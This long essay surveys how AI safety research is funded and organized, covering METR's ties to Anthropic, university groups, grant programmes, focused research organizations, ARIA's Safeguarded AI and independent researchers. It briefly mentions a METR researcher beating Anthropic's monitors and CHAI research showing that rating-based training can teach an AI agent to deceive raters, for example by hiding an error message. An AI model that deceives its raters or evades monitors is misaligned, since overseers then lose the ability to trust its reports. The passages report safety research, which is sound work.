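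The link between this fortune and METR is weaker. METR's list of supporters includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, though it ends with "many others". METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) names MacKenzie Scott among the backers of its first large grant, and her fortune comes from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Few very rich donors have no stake in AI, so it makes more sense to look at how much of METR's income depends on any one donor. According to Impala's profile, no source provided half or more in 2025, which is only partly reassuring because one donor could still have provided 45%.

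Anthropic's control of access puts stronger pressure on METR than a donor's shares do. METR could replace a lost donor, but only Anthropic can show it the company's internal models. METR's published work on Anthropic does not look like the work of a captured assessor. METR reported that its researcher had beaten the company's monitors. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it also questioned the method of one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low. This is only modest evidence of independence, because a dependent assessor might also criticize the method and accept the conclusion. Only a METR report that seriously damaged Anthropic, followed by renewed access, would settle the question.

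### Does Anthropic fund the whole field?

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, made a broader charge in *AISN #86* on 24 November 2026. It claimed that Anthropic's leadership "built most of the AI safety ecosystem and is roughly its sole funder", and that researchers avoid criticizing the company for fear of losing grants or jobs. The Center was campaigning against Anthropic at the time. Six days earlier, it had published a statement declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signatories included Nobel laureates and a co-founder of the rival company xAI.

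"Sole funder" is wrong as a description of funding in 2026. Governments account for about 44% of the grants in the event table, and METR and FAR.AI do not list Anthropic's leaders among their funders. The claim is more plausible as a forecast. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the stock market launch makes that equity much easier to sell. Even a small part of the pledged money could exceed all the grants the field has received so far.

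It is hard to tell whether the prospect already silences people, because a researcher who decides against writing a critical post leaves no record of that decision. The Center says it collected more than 1,000 signatures, so plenty of people were willing to criticize Anthropic in public, but many of them may never have needed a safety grant.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the claim about funding. The closest thing to a reply came earlier, in October, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to a different criticism. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, had questioned what kind of company Anthropic was. According to thezvi, Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These examples are relevant to Anthropic's motives, but they do not show whether a nonprofit that hopes for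 money from Anthropic's founders can speak freely about the company.

### Strengths and common failures

Outside organizations are useful to governments partly because they have no AI model to defend. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, gave evidence to the US Senate on the dangers of AI agents. An OpenAI employee could have described the Hugging Face attack in more detail, but senators would have had to allow for the company's interest in how it was portrayed. Outside organizations can also study questions that no company has an urgent reason to answer. The Frontier Risk Report compared four competing companies, which none of those companies could have done alone.

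The most common weakness is having too few donors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field, tried to raise $6 million in December 2025. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. Moskovitz later gave $10 million, more than five times the small donors' total. His foundation's shares in Anthropic evidently did not stop him from funding MIRI, which opposes the race to build superintelligence in which Anthropic is a leading competitor. Still, an organization that depends this much on one donor has to worry about him changing his mind. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, has a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists more than $34 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, two-thirds of it in a single grant in October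 2026.

Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, but METR's progress report credits "strong interest from candidates" for its recent hires. Both can be true if many people apply but few can judge a company's increasingly technical arguments that its models are safe, and those few could also work for the companies.

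Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes a series of outside experts taking company jobs in 2026. One is Atoosa Kasirzadeh, co-author of the study of 1,780 papers mentioned earlier, who left a university for Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of a US professor in fields such as economics and philosophy, and gets access to unreleased models. Most of Hashim's examples are academics. Institutes can usually pay more than universities, but they can't offer the same access to models.

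Start-ups risk letting sales crowd out research. Apollo wants to sell monitoring tools to companies at the frontier of AI agents while also evaluating frontier companies' models, so it may one day have to publish a damaging report about a customer. Even without such a conflict, customers' deadlines could take priority over research on scheming, which usually has none. Ten months after the change, there was little public sign of a problem. Apollo had opened an office in San Francisco, was hiring for its research on scheming, and had published detailed proposals for assessing companies from the inside. The pressure will probably grow once investors expect revenue.

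State institutes are exposed to politics because a government can order them to withhold reports, which a donor could not normally do to a nonprofit. In June 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #172* that the US government had told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing evaluations. The center's staff could keep testing models, but researchers and the public would no longer learn the results.

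## University groups

Tenured professors are harder to silence than researchers at state institutes, which governments can stop from publishing, or at companies, which can dismiss employees who criticize them. Tenure is a permanent post that a university can normally end only for misconduct or in a financial emergency. But it protects only the professor, and the students who do most of a group's work leave after a few years. The grants that pay them often run out sooner.

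### How a group works

A professor's group usually has a handful of doctoral students and perhaps one or two postdoctoral researchers, who already have doctorates and work on short contracts. The professor applies for grants, agrees a topic with each student and divides the computing budget. Universities promote professors largely on their publications, and an American professor typically has six or seven years to earn tenure. Economists have modelled scientists as accepting lower pay in exchange for the freedom to choose their own questions. In practice, professors get most of that freedom after tenure, because working on a risky question before then could end their careers.

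A doctorate lasts much longer than OpenAI's Superalignment or Mission Alignment team did. The *Our People* page of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI lists FAR.AI founder Adam Gleave as a doctoral student there from 2017 to 2023, and other former students took four or five years.

Hiring is slow because doctoral admissions run once a year. Emma Pierson, a Berkeley professor, asked students who wanted to join her in autumn 2025 to apply in autumn 2024. Hadfield-Menell, who runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, tells applicants that he typically can't meet them outside the standard admissions process. If one of the five lie-detector researchers resigned in January, a company could have a replacement by the spring. A professor who had just missed the December deadline would wait about 20 months for a new student, who would then spend much of the first year in classes. A postdoctoral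 researcher could start sooner if a grant could pay for one.

Promoting researchers for their publications also keeps projects small. In machine learning, the first author of a paper gets most of the credit, so most students on a project of ten would have little to show an employer. Ten projects, each with its own paper, suit everyone better. Few students can take a year to repeat someone else's experiment and check the result.

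A doctoral student interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. That is enough for experiments on small open models or many queries to a commercial one, but not for a training run anywhere near the frontier. Yoshua Bengio, a professor, set up LawZero as a separate nonprofit to build Scientist AI.

### Berkeley and MIT

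The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by Stuart Russell, has operated at Berkeley since 2016. Its page lists 10 faculty members, 7 research fellows, 21 graduate students and only one research engineer, a ratio that would be unusual in a company. At least four of the faculty members work at other universities, and several study health, robotics or psychology more than alignment. Parts of the list are badly out of date. One entry describes a move in July 2018 as upcoming, and another describes Beth Barnes, an intern in 2017, as a researcher at OpenAI rather than the founder of METR.

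Independent donors fund the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) through gifts, according to its *Progress Report* (2023). The center also reaches people outside its staff through its annual workshop, and invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to the tenth (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026).

CHAI's best-known line of work concerns assistance games, mathematical models in which an AI system helps a person without knowing the person's goals and has to infer them from what the person does. Because the system is unsure what the person wants, it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Students have worked on assistance games since the center's first years, including students who joined in 2024. Tenure makes that persistence possible, but it would equally protect a professor who kept pursuing a failed idea, and outsiders may need years to tell whether an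 idea has failed.

Other CHAI work is closer to current products. Scott Emmons, a former student now at Google DeepMind, helped show how training an AI on people's ratings can teach it to deceive them when it sees more than they do. For example, an agent that hides an error message may get a better rating from someone who sees only its final report.

Hadfield-Menell worked on related problems at CHAI before he moved to MIT. His Algorithmic Alignment Group lists eight papers from 2025 on its *Research* page, including one on assistance games. Another describes "model tampering attacks", in which testers alter a model's weights or internal activity to see whether it still has abilities that safety training seemed to have removed. A third reports that common tests of a model's cultural values give unreliable results.

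The MIT group has also criticized the industry's methods. In 2023 it published a long survey of the flaws of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A year later it argued that auditors can't assess a model rigorously if they can only send it questions and read the answers. Employees of a company that sells chatbots would have found either paper harder to publish. The 2023 survey had 32 authors, including several CHAI students, which shows that university researchers can work together in large numbers. But a survey is easy to divide among many people and needs almost no computing power, while an experiment of the same size would need a manager and a budget.

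One student, Stephen Casper, co-authored six of the MIT group's eight papers in 2025 and five of its six in 2024. He has since finished his doctorate, and MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)* profile now lists him as an assistant professor at Harvard. The field has probably gained a second group, but the MIT group has lost the co-author of most of its recent papers. Professors leave too, at least for a time. Anca Dragan runs safety research at Google DeepMind, although she is still on CHAI's faculty list. Tenure does not protect a research centre from closure. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and New York University's alignment group ended the same year.

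### Research with human participants

Unlike most other organizations in the field, universities have ethics boards that review studies with human participants before they begin. The boards check the risks to them and whether participants have properly agreed to take part.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about what they thought of such studies and what stopped them from doing more. Of the interviewees, 14 were academics, two worked at nonprofits and one worked in industry. The three non-academics all said that the lack of a formal ethics review made this research difficult where they worked. One of them, a policy manager at a nonprofit, gets around this by funding student fellowships at universities, which the manager also considers more neutral than companies.

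Bo and colleagues present this point as part of a broader view that universities are the best place for human research. They attribute it to only one interviewee, so it is better read as a sensible argument than as a finding about what the field believes. A nonprofit could also hire an outside ethics board, but neutrality is harder to obtain, especially for a company studying whether its own chatbot harms people.

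Academics have ethics boards but do not necessarily run many studies with human participants. One interviewee had fully developed a study of how people's brains respond to AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but had to drop it after losing a major grant. At the student's figure of $1,000 a paper, the same money would pay for 300 computational papers. Another interviewee described a colleague who was running a large study with participants but wanted to return to building benchmarks, because a benchmark can give a good result in a few months.

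Several interviewees said that their advisers or institutions discouraged human research or did not recognize its value. One student, whose adviser mainly wanted better benchmark scores, was working other interests into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Students therefore don't necessarily have a professor's freedom to choose research questions.

The survey by Bo and colleagues gives less support to the common complaint about pressure to publish. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time at 2.6 and lack of funding at 2.3 as barriers to human research, but effects on publications and careers at only about 1. Some of the pressure to publish may be reflected in the answers about time, since researchers who spend a year recruiting participants don't publish a paper that year. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and they acknowledge that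 the people most sceptical of human research were probably the least likely to agree to an interview.

### Why company papers get more citations

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Berkeley and MIT. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and used keywords and language models to identify 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among its authors, so if two of four worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

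By this count, the six universities produced 438 safety papers and the companies produced 255. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the universities. Across all generative AI papers, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers averaged 22.

Strauss and colleagues also estimated a paper's chance of being among the 1% most cited, using all the generative AI papers and adjusting for whether a paper was about safety and which part of safety it dealt with. Company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of university papers. The estimated probability was below 1% or 2% for university papers and around 9% for company papers. The 9% can't apply to company papers in general, because 9% of the 2,157 in the sample would be 194, about twice as many as the top 1% can hold. It presumably describes the best-cited topics, so the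 difference in odds is the safer figure.

Some of the gap may reflect quality. Companies hire many of the best researchers and can pay for larger experiments, which often produce better evidence. But fame and access to the right model also bring citations. The data omit OpenAI's best-known paper on training a model to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations and would have raised the company's total by nearly three quarters. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, so almost anyone writing about how chatbots work has a reason to cite the paper. A university group with the same idea but without the model would have written a much less useful paper.

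Likewise, if a doctoral group tested the lie detector on small open models and a company tested an identical one on its newest product, journalists would write about the company's result and later researchers would compare their own detectors with the company's. Companies can also be selective about what they publish. OpenAI's 64 papers averaged 278 citations, while the 878 from Carnegie Mellon, many of which must have been student work, averaged 19. Strauss and colleagues note that citation counts do not show who had the original idea.

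A promotion committee that relies on citations may therefore steer professors towards subjects on which companies have the advantage. Universities write a larger share of the papers on subjects where companies publish little. They produced 2.3 generative AI papers for every company paper, but 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' 8. Both misinformation counts are small, and they come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, a crude way to find papers. Researchers outside the companies also lack records of how people use AI products, and Strauss and colleagues want companies to share these records.

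### Grants for academic alignment research

Several funders have tried to make up for what universities lack. In February 2025 Coefficient Giving opened a call for technical safety research in 21 areas, with plans to spend about $40 million in five months. Grants could range from credits for using a commercial model to enough money to start a new organization. Applicants began with a short expression of interest instead of a full proposal, which suits a professor who needs an answer before the next admissions round.

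Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced $10 million for 27 safety projects in the same month, an average of about $370,000 each. It also supports individuals through its AI2050 fellowships. Its profile of Dylan Hadfield-Menell lists him as an early-career fellow in 2022, when he was still an assistant professor. A grant at that stage can be more useful than a larger one ten years later, because it lets a professor take on alignment students before the tenure decision.

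The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers the broadest package of support. The institute's page *The Alignment Project* reports over £27 million for more than 60 projects in the first round, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million and an average of around £450,000. Grantees can also get credits for cloud computing and commercial models, and can discuss their work with an alignment researcher from the institute. These discussions should help a mathematician or economist who is new to the subject and has no colleague nearby who works on it.

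Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) valued Amazon's cloud credits at £5 million. Split evenly among 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each, roughly a hundred times the cost of the student's typical paper. This is enough for serious experiments on open models, but not for work that needs a frontier model's weights.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the government fund, about a fifth of the total, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Anthropic and Microsoft also support the fund. Giving through the government puts some distance between a company and the professors who may criticize it, though less than METR keeps by refusing payment from AI companies.

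Bo and colleagues argue that calls for proposals framed around technical alignment, including the Alignment Project's, discourage researchers from proposing studies with people. They did not test this, but a psychologist could reasonably conclude from such a call that it was meant for someone else.

The Alignment Project may also have been too brief to change how universities hire. Government Technology reported that a second round would open in summer 2026. The AI Security Institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Its smaller scheme, the *AISI Challenge Fund*, pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project. A student who starts a doctorate on an Alignment Project grant in 2026 may not finish until 2031, and the professor will probably have to find other money for the later years.

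## Focused research organizations and ARPA-style programmes

A grant from the Alignment Project gives a professor's group more money and perhaps two more people, but otherwise changes little. Some problems need a larger effort that need not be permanent, such as a focused research organization (FRO), which has its own team work on one product, or an ARPA-style programme, whose director funds many outside teams.

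With an ordinary grant, a researcher proposes a project, a funder approves it, and the two have little contact until the final report. FROs and ARPA-style programmes work differently. An FRO is more like a start-up, with executives, engineers and a plan, but unlike a start-up's investors, its donors don't expect a profit or expect the organization to outlive its first product. The five lie-detector researchers would be too few for an FRO, but an ARPA-style director might well fund them as one of ten teams.

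### The case for FROs

In 2021, Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up FROs. A year later, they and their colleagues argued in a Nature comment article, *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, that academia, venture capitalists and government laboratories all pass over certain mid-scale projects.

The argument rests on the idea of a public good, which many people can use without paying and without using it up. A free dataset might save fifty laboratories a year's work each, but its makers can't charge for it, so investors won't fund it. A professor could make a small version, but the full one might need twenty engineers for several years and yield two papers. The Federation of American Scientists points out that academic incentives discourage this kind of work. Government-funded research centres could afford it, but Marblestone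 and Gamick (2025), in *Focused Research Organizations*, say that even well-resourced centres struggle to assemble an interdisciplinary team quickly when someone spots a new gap.

An FRO typically receives $20 million to $100 million in total over about five years, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's repost of the Nature summary. That is $4 million to $20 million a year, a range that includes METR's 2025 budget. Before it starts, the team commits to milestones with stated deadlines, such as making a measurement ten times sharper or collecting a fixed amount of data.

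This evidence makes a good case that the gap exists, but a weaker one that FROs fill it well, because the form is so young. E11 Bio, which develops tools for mapping the brain, launched in 2022, and its *Focused Research Organization* describes it as one of the first FROs. Even the earliest FROs have therefore not yet reached the end of a five-year term. The Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* argues for more research organizations outside universities, but concedes that many of the new ones are too recent to have clear results.

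The funded FRO closest to alignment is probably the Lean FRO, which Convergent Research helped launch in 2023. It develops Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Lean is useful for proving that software is safe, and just as useful to AI companies that want to train models to do mathematics. The Institute for Progress has also proposed an FRO that would use AI to rewrite insecure open-source software, though this is more security work than alignment. LawZero, which has about $30 million and one system to build, resembles an FRO except that it has no fixed end date.

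Governments may take over some of the funding from philanthropists. In December 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a scheme to fund full-time teams outside the usual university grants. The teams would resemble FROs, but the scheme covers technology in general, so an alignment group would compete with groups from other fields for the money.

### How an ARPA-style programme works

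The United States founded its Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1958 to develop military technology. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) identifies two main elements of the agency's model. Its administrative flexibility lets it hire and sign contracts without the usual government delays, and its programme directors have unusual authority over the research.

A programme begins when the agency hires a director, often from a university or a company, for a fixed term, typically three to five years. The director chooses a goal that looks possible but nobody is pursuing properly, divides it into problems that separate teams can work on, and selects the teams. Peer reviewers may advise, but the director can fund a proposal they disliked, or several rival approaches when it is too early to know which will work.

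The contracts set technical targets, and the director meets the teams often enough to know whether they are on course. A team with a surprising result may get more money or a new target. One that falls behind may lose its contract, as has happened at ARPA-E, the American energy agency built on the same model. The director leaves when their term ends, and the agency can give the next director a different problem.

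Arati Prabhakar, a former director of DARPA, credits much of the agency's success to these empowered managers, according to the Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022). The Institute argues that because the person who designs the research also controls the money, they can act on what an experiment shows instead of a guess made in a grant application two years earlier. The same reasoning supports FROs, except that the head of the team holds the authority.

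Azoulay and colleagues expect the ARPA model to suit mission-oriented work on technologies at the start of an S-curve, in fields where the existing system of innovation is inefficient, rather than all research. An S-curve describes how a technology tends to improve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Near the start, a few million pounds can show that an idea works and attract much larger investors. If companies are already spending billions on a technology, a public agency's contribution is unlikely to matter. A mission gives the director a standard for judging the teams, without which it is hard to decide which of two good projects should get more money.

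Giving one person so much authority also makes mistakes and favouritism harder to catch. The UK set up its version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), in 2022 with few of the normal rules on public spending. Amin and Wichers found in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that ARIA had awarded £10.9 million to an American venture capital firm one day after the firm registered a British subsidiary. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams in the UK, and that its contracts for the rest protect the benefits to the UK. Amin and Wichers examined awards from across ARIA, and their findings do not show that its AI safety money was misspent.

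### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the clearest test of the model in AI safety so far. Its first director, David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, set out the original thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (February 2024). He wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in places such as power grids under mathematical guarantees of safety. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

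A gatekeeper might be used, for example, with an AI system that designs a controller for the batteries on a power grid. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as "the chance of a blackout tomorrow must stay below 1 in 100,000". The AI system must then supply both the controller and a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the controller meets the specification.

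One kind of certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state of the grid. V is never negative, it is at least 1 in any blackout, and it never rises on average from one moment to the next while the controller is running. The probability of ever reaching a blackout is therefore at most the value of V in the starting state. If that value is 0.000005, the risk is at most 1 in 200,000, and the controller passes. Finding such a function can take an enormous search, but checking one is much easier, so the checker can be a small program that people understand. Nobody has to trust the AI system that found the function. The proof applies only to the model of the grid, so it doesn't cover ice on the power lines if the engineers left that out.

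Dalrymple divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. The tools included languages for writing models, specifications and proofs, and software for handling them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects on the tools. Most of the recipients are at British universities, but two are independent researchers and others work in Pisa and Tallinn. Together the recipients were to produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a further £14.2 million for three to six teams to write the software and design the interfaces.

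In April 2025, ARIA funded nine teams to work on the applications, including two led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to find out where a guaranteed AI system would be useful.

The machine-learning part was the most unusual. Up to five teams were funded for three and a half months to write full proposals, and ARIA planned to give one nonprofit £18 million (roughly $24 million) to train AI systems to do the gatekeeper's work. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists the June call for "a single founding team or entity". This would have been close to a small FRO inside an ARPA-style programme, because one team would have had a large budget for a single job.

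ARIA never chose the team. In a November 2025 ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought AI companies would soon produce most of the capabilities he had planned to fund. Shortly before applications closed, he told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably pick nobody, and the officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed once he realized this was a real option, and the chief executive agreed too.

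A research council would have found it much harder to cancel its largest planned award so late, and a weaker director might have given the £18 million to the best applicant anyway. The cancellation did hurt the applicants, who had spent months preparing. The decision also fits the conditions that Azoulay and colleagues set out. By late 2025, training models to write code and proofs was no longer a neglected, early-stage technology, because several of the richest companies in the world were doing it.

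#### The changes of 2026

ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for applications in power grids, supply chains and similar systems, and turned towards cybersecurity. The nine existing projects could finish, and ARIA considered extending a few. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects the public only if people can't use the same model without it, so open availability removed much of the reason to demonstrate one.

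Kathleen Fisher became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. She had earlier run an American defence programme that used mathematical proofs to protect vehicle software, including a helicopter's, from hackers. Around the same time, Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on Safeguarded AI since before its launch, replaced him as director. The contracts for the tools did not change.

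The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* covers Dalrymple's thinking after he stepped down. He had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe to 5% and had become interested in moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, as a route to aligned AI. The programme was built around his vision and could easily have collapsed when his interests changed, but through both good management and luck, he had a successor who already knew the work.

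In May 2026, Ammann published a new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. She moved the £18 million to the tools and gave up on winning early international agreement on gatekeepers, which she judged less likely than before. The new aim is to make society more resilient by letting fleets of AI agents produce software and other systems, with proofs that these systems work as intended. The programme will end in late 2027.

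Cybersecurity was a sensible first target because proofs are valuable there and have been very laborious for people to produce. According to ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), verifying the 9,300 lines of one secure operating-system kernel took about 27 person-years, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. On a recent benchmark, ordinary language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of tasks in one verification language, but only 27% in Lean.

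The call shows how closely an ARPA-style director can manage outside teams. Each team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. A separate paid team then spends a week attacking it, and in the eighth week the builders choose their next target, which ARIA must approve. Even software with a correct proof needs this test, because the specification may have left out a possible attack. ARIA expected teams of two to four people, with budgets of £2.5 million to £3.5 million and up to £200,000 of computing per cycle. Over eight cycles, computing could come to £1.6 million, about half of a typical budget. A university group would find the pace difficult, since a doctoral thesis takes much longer than two months.

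ARIA had planned to spend £20 million on three to six teams of builders and one team of attackers. By October, according to ARIA, it was funding eight projects with £22 million, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. It also kept the call open and is due to tell the next applicants its decisions on 30 November. It now lists 15 theory projects as active and seven as closed, which could include both contracts that ran their full course and ones that ARIA cut short.

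Safeguarded AI has shown that a public agency can drop a plan within weeks when the facts change. It is too early to tell whether the new plan works, because the central toolkit is unfinished and the cybersecurity teams, which were due to start in September 2026, have had time for little more than one cycle.

The programme has also moved away from alignment. The 2024 plan was a way to control powerful AI systems whose motives nobody could check, while the 2026 plan mostly uses AI to make other software secure. Because of the proof checker, people still don't have to trust the AI system's answer, and a secure container for AI agents would help with control. But Ammann acknowledges that the programme's gains from AI agents depend on how aligned and reliable the agents are. Ammann also lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, and the programme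 relies on others for the research to keep them steerable.

### A toolkit and a theory

A shared interpretability toolkit is a good project for an FRO. Researchers who study the insides of models often write their own software, which other groups struggle to reuse. A founder could promise that within three years, any researcher will be able to load any of 20 open models and reproduce 50 published results in a day. Outsiders could check whether the team had succeeded. Employing 30 people at $300,000 each a year would cost $45 million over five years, and computing would add $15 million. The total of $60 million is in the middle of the usual range for an FRO.

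The main danger is that the team builds the wrong thing. Interpretability researchers still disagree about which methods reveal what a model is computing, and a toolkit could reproduce 50 results that later turn out to mean little. AI also changes quickly, and Dalrymple's plan for machine learning was out of date 21 months after he published it, well within the life of an FRO. ARIA could cancel because it had not yet signed the main contract. The head of an FRO with 30 employees and a donor's promise would find it harder to conclude that the product was no longer needed.

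An ARPA-style director could pay six small teams to try different methods for 18 months and then give most of the money to the best one or two. This is the better choice while researchers disagree about the methods, but it could leave them with six incompatible toolkits if the director never forces a decision. Once most researchers agree on what the software should do, an FRO is more likely to produce something that works smoothly and has a decent manual. In either case, somebody has to maintain the toolkit afterwards. Ammann lists maintenance, documentation and governance among the problems that Safeguarded AI still has to solve before it ends.

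A theory of goals in learned systems is a much worse fit for an FRO. It would explain when a trained model has a goal, how to tell what the goal is, and whether the goal would survive further training. Nobody knows what a correct theory would look like, so nobody can set a milestone that reliably measures progress toward it. A team could promise to predict the goals of ten small trained agents and get eight right, perhaps with a trick that works only on small agents. With donors expecting the milestone and a closing date approaching, even careful researchers would be tempted to use such a trick.

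An ARPA-style programme copes somewhat better, since the director can replace a milestone that turns out to measure the wrong thing. Safeguarded AI paid for basic theory, including Vanessa Kosoy's project "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", which is now closed. But its theorists had a definite product to deliver, namely languages that the software teams could use. For a theory of goals, the director would have to judge progress largely by taste, and a three-year term leaves little time to find out whether that taste was good.

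By the standards of Azoulay and colleagues, such a theory has a mission, and few investors will pay for it. It lacks a curve, because researchers have no agreed measure for judging whether the next result is an improvement. A director could reasonably spend two years and a few million pounds looking for one, by paying ten theorists with rival definitions of a goal to test those definitions on the same trained models. If one definition predicted the models' behaviour much better than the others, the director could build a larger programme on it. If none did, most of the theorists would need a funder who could wait longer.

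## Independent researchers and volunteer collaborations

Theorists who can't find a funder willing to wait for an organization's results sometimes become independent researchers and choose their own questions. Other people do research in their spare time through volunteer collaborations. Anyone can join these, and the contributors share the credit.

Both forms differ from a fellowship such as MATS, where staff select participants, match them with mentors and run the programme for a fixed number of months. An independent researcher has more control over the research question and the results than most people in companies or university groups, but the funding often runs out within a year. A volunteer collaboration can continue as long as people keep taking part.

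### Living on a personal grant

For years the usual place to apply for funding was the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialized in small, early grants. EA Funds, the charity programme that ran it, reports that the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000. From January 2022 to April 2023 the fund accepted 37% of applications and typically replied within a month, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues.

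The fund closed in August 2026. Its head, Caleb Parikh, wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that he and the other managers preferred to spend their time on other work. He added that many of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, had been legally complex. About a quarter of the remaining money, roughly $1 million, went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The managers planned to distribute most of the rest through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round that is also open to individuals.

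Independent researchers can still apply to several funders in late 2026. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and accepts applications at any time. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, makes grants of two main sizes. Its *Grants* page lists 1,359 Rapid Grants of up to $20,000, averaging about $3,200, and 84 Career Transition Grants of $20,000 to $200,000, averaging about $63,000. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* covers independent study as well as degrees. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, in its 2025 terms, offered individuals and organizations from $10,000 to over $300,000.

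The larger BlueDot grants leave researchers less freedom than the word "independent" suggests. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, grantees must work full-time, send weekly progress updates and meet a contact at BlueDot to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. By contrast, a foundation would probably ask the five lie-detector researchers for a report once or twice a year. The BlueDot meetings also give grantees some of the feedback they would get from a colleague or manager in a regular job. Most other feedback comes from posting drafts on forums such as LessWrong, where researchers can choose whether to comment, or from renting a desk near other people in the field.

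Independent researchers can run modest experiments without spending much on computing power. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports that most of the organization's first 77 grants paid for computing and the use of commercial models, typically at a few hundred dollars each. That is enough to run evaluations or repeat a published experiment on a small model, but no personal grant buys access to a frontier model's weights.

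Independent researchers have little legal protection. BlueDot's agreement states that the grantee is not its employee, worker or contractor. Grantees have to work out their own taxes and get no sick pay or pension from BlueDot. If an AI company suspends their account for testing its model too aggressively, they have no employer's lawyer to help them. Some independent researchers use a fiscal sponsor, which can accept money from foundations that don't pay individuals and usually keeps a percentage.

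Researchers who depend on grants may have to seek new funding months before their current grant ends. Foresight reviewed applications quarterly and aimed to decide within eight weeks of each deadline, so an applicant who had just missed one could wait nearly five months for an answer. A researcher with a one-year grant would therefore have to apply again after about seven months, perhaps before having much to show. EA Funds acknowledges that people who can't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a secure job instead.

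One independent researcher, commenting on Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, described leaving a job, spending four months learning and working on a camp project, and then going through two rounds of MATS. At the time of the comment, they had worked independently for about a year and had eight and a half months of funding left.

### What became of the grantees

A few independent researchers have done influential work. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, wrote about how the brain's learning and reward systems might help researchers make brain-like AI safe. His posts were widely read in the field, and he later joined the Astera Institute, a nonprofit. John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will use many of the same concepts, such as "tree", because those concepts summarize the world efficiently. If he is right,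 researchers should find it easier to locate human concepts inside an AI model. Both men worked mainly on theory, which needs little computing power and no access to frontier models.

Byrnes and Wentworth are well known because their work became influential, so their careers don't show how often independent researchers succeed. Someone who spent a year on a theory, published nothing and went back to writing software would not come up as an example. A fair estimate of the success rate has to begin with a list of everyone who received funding.

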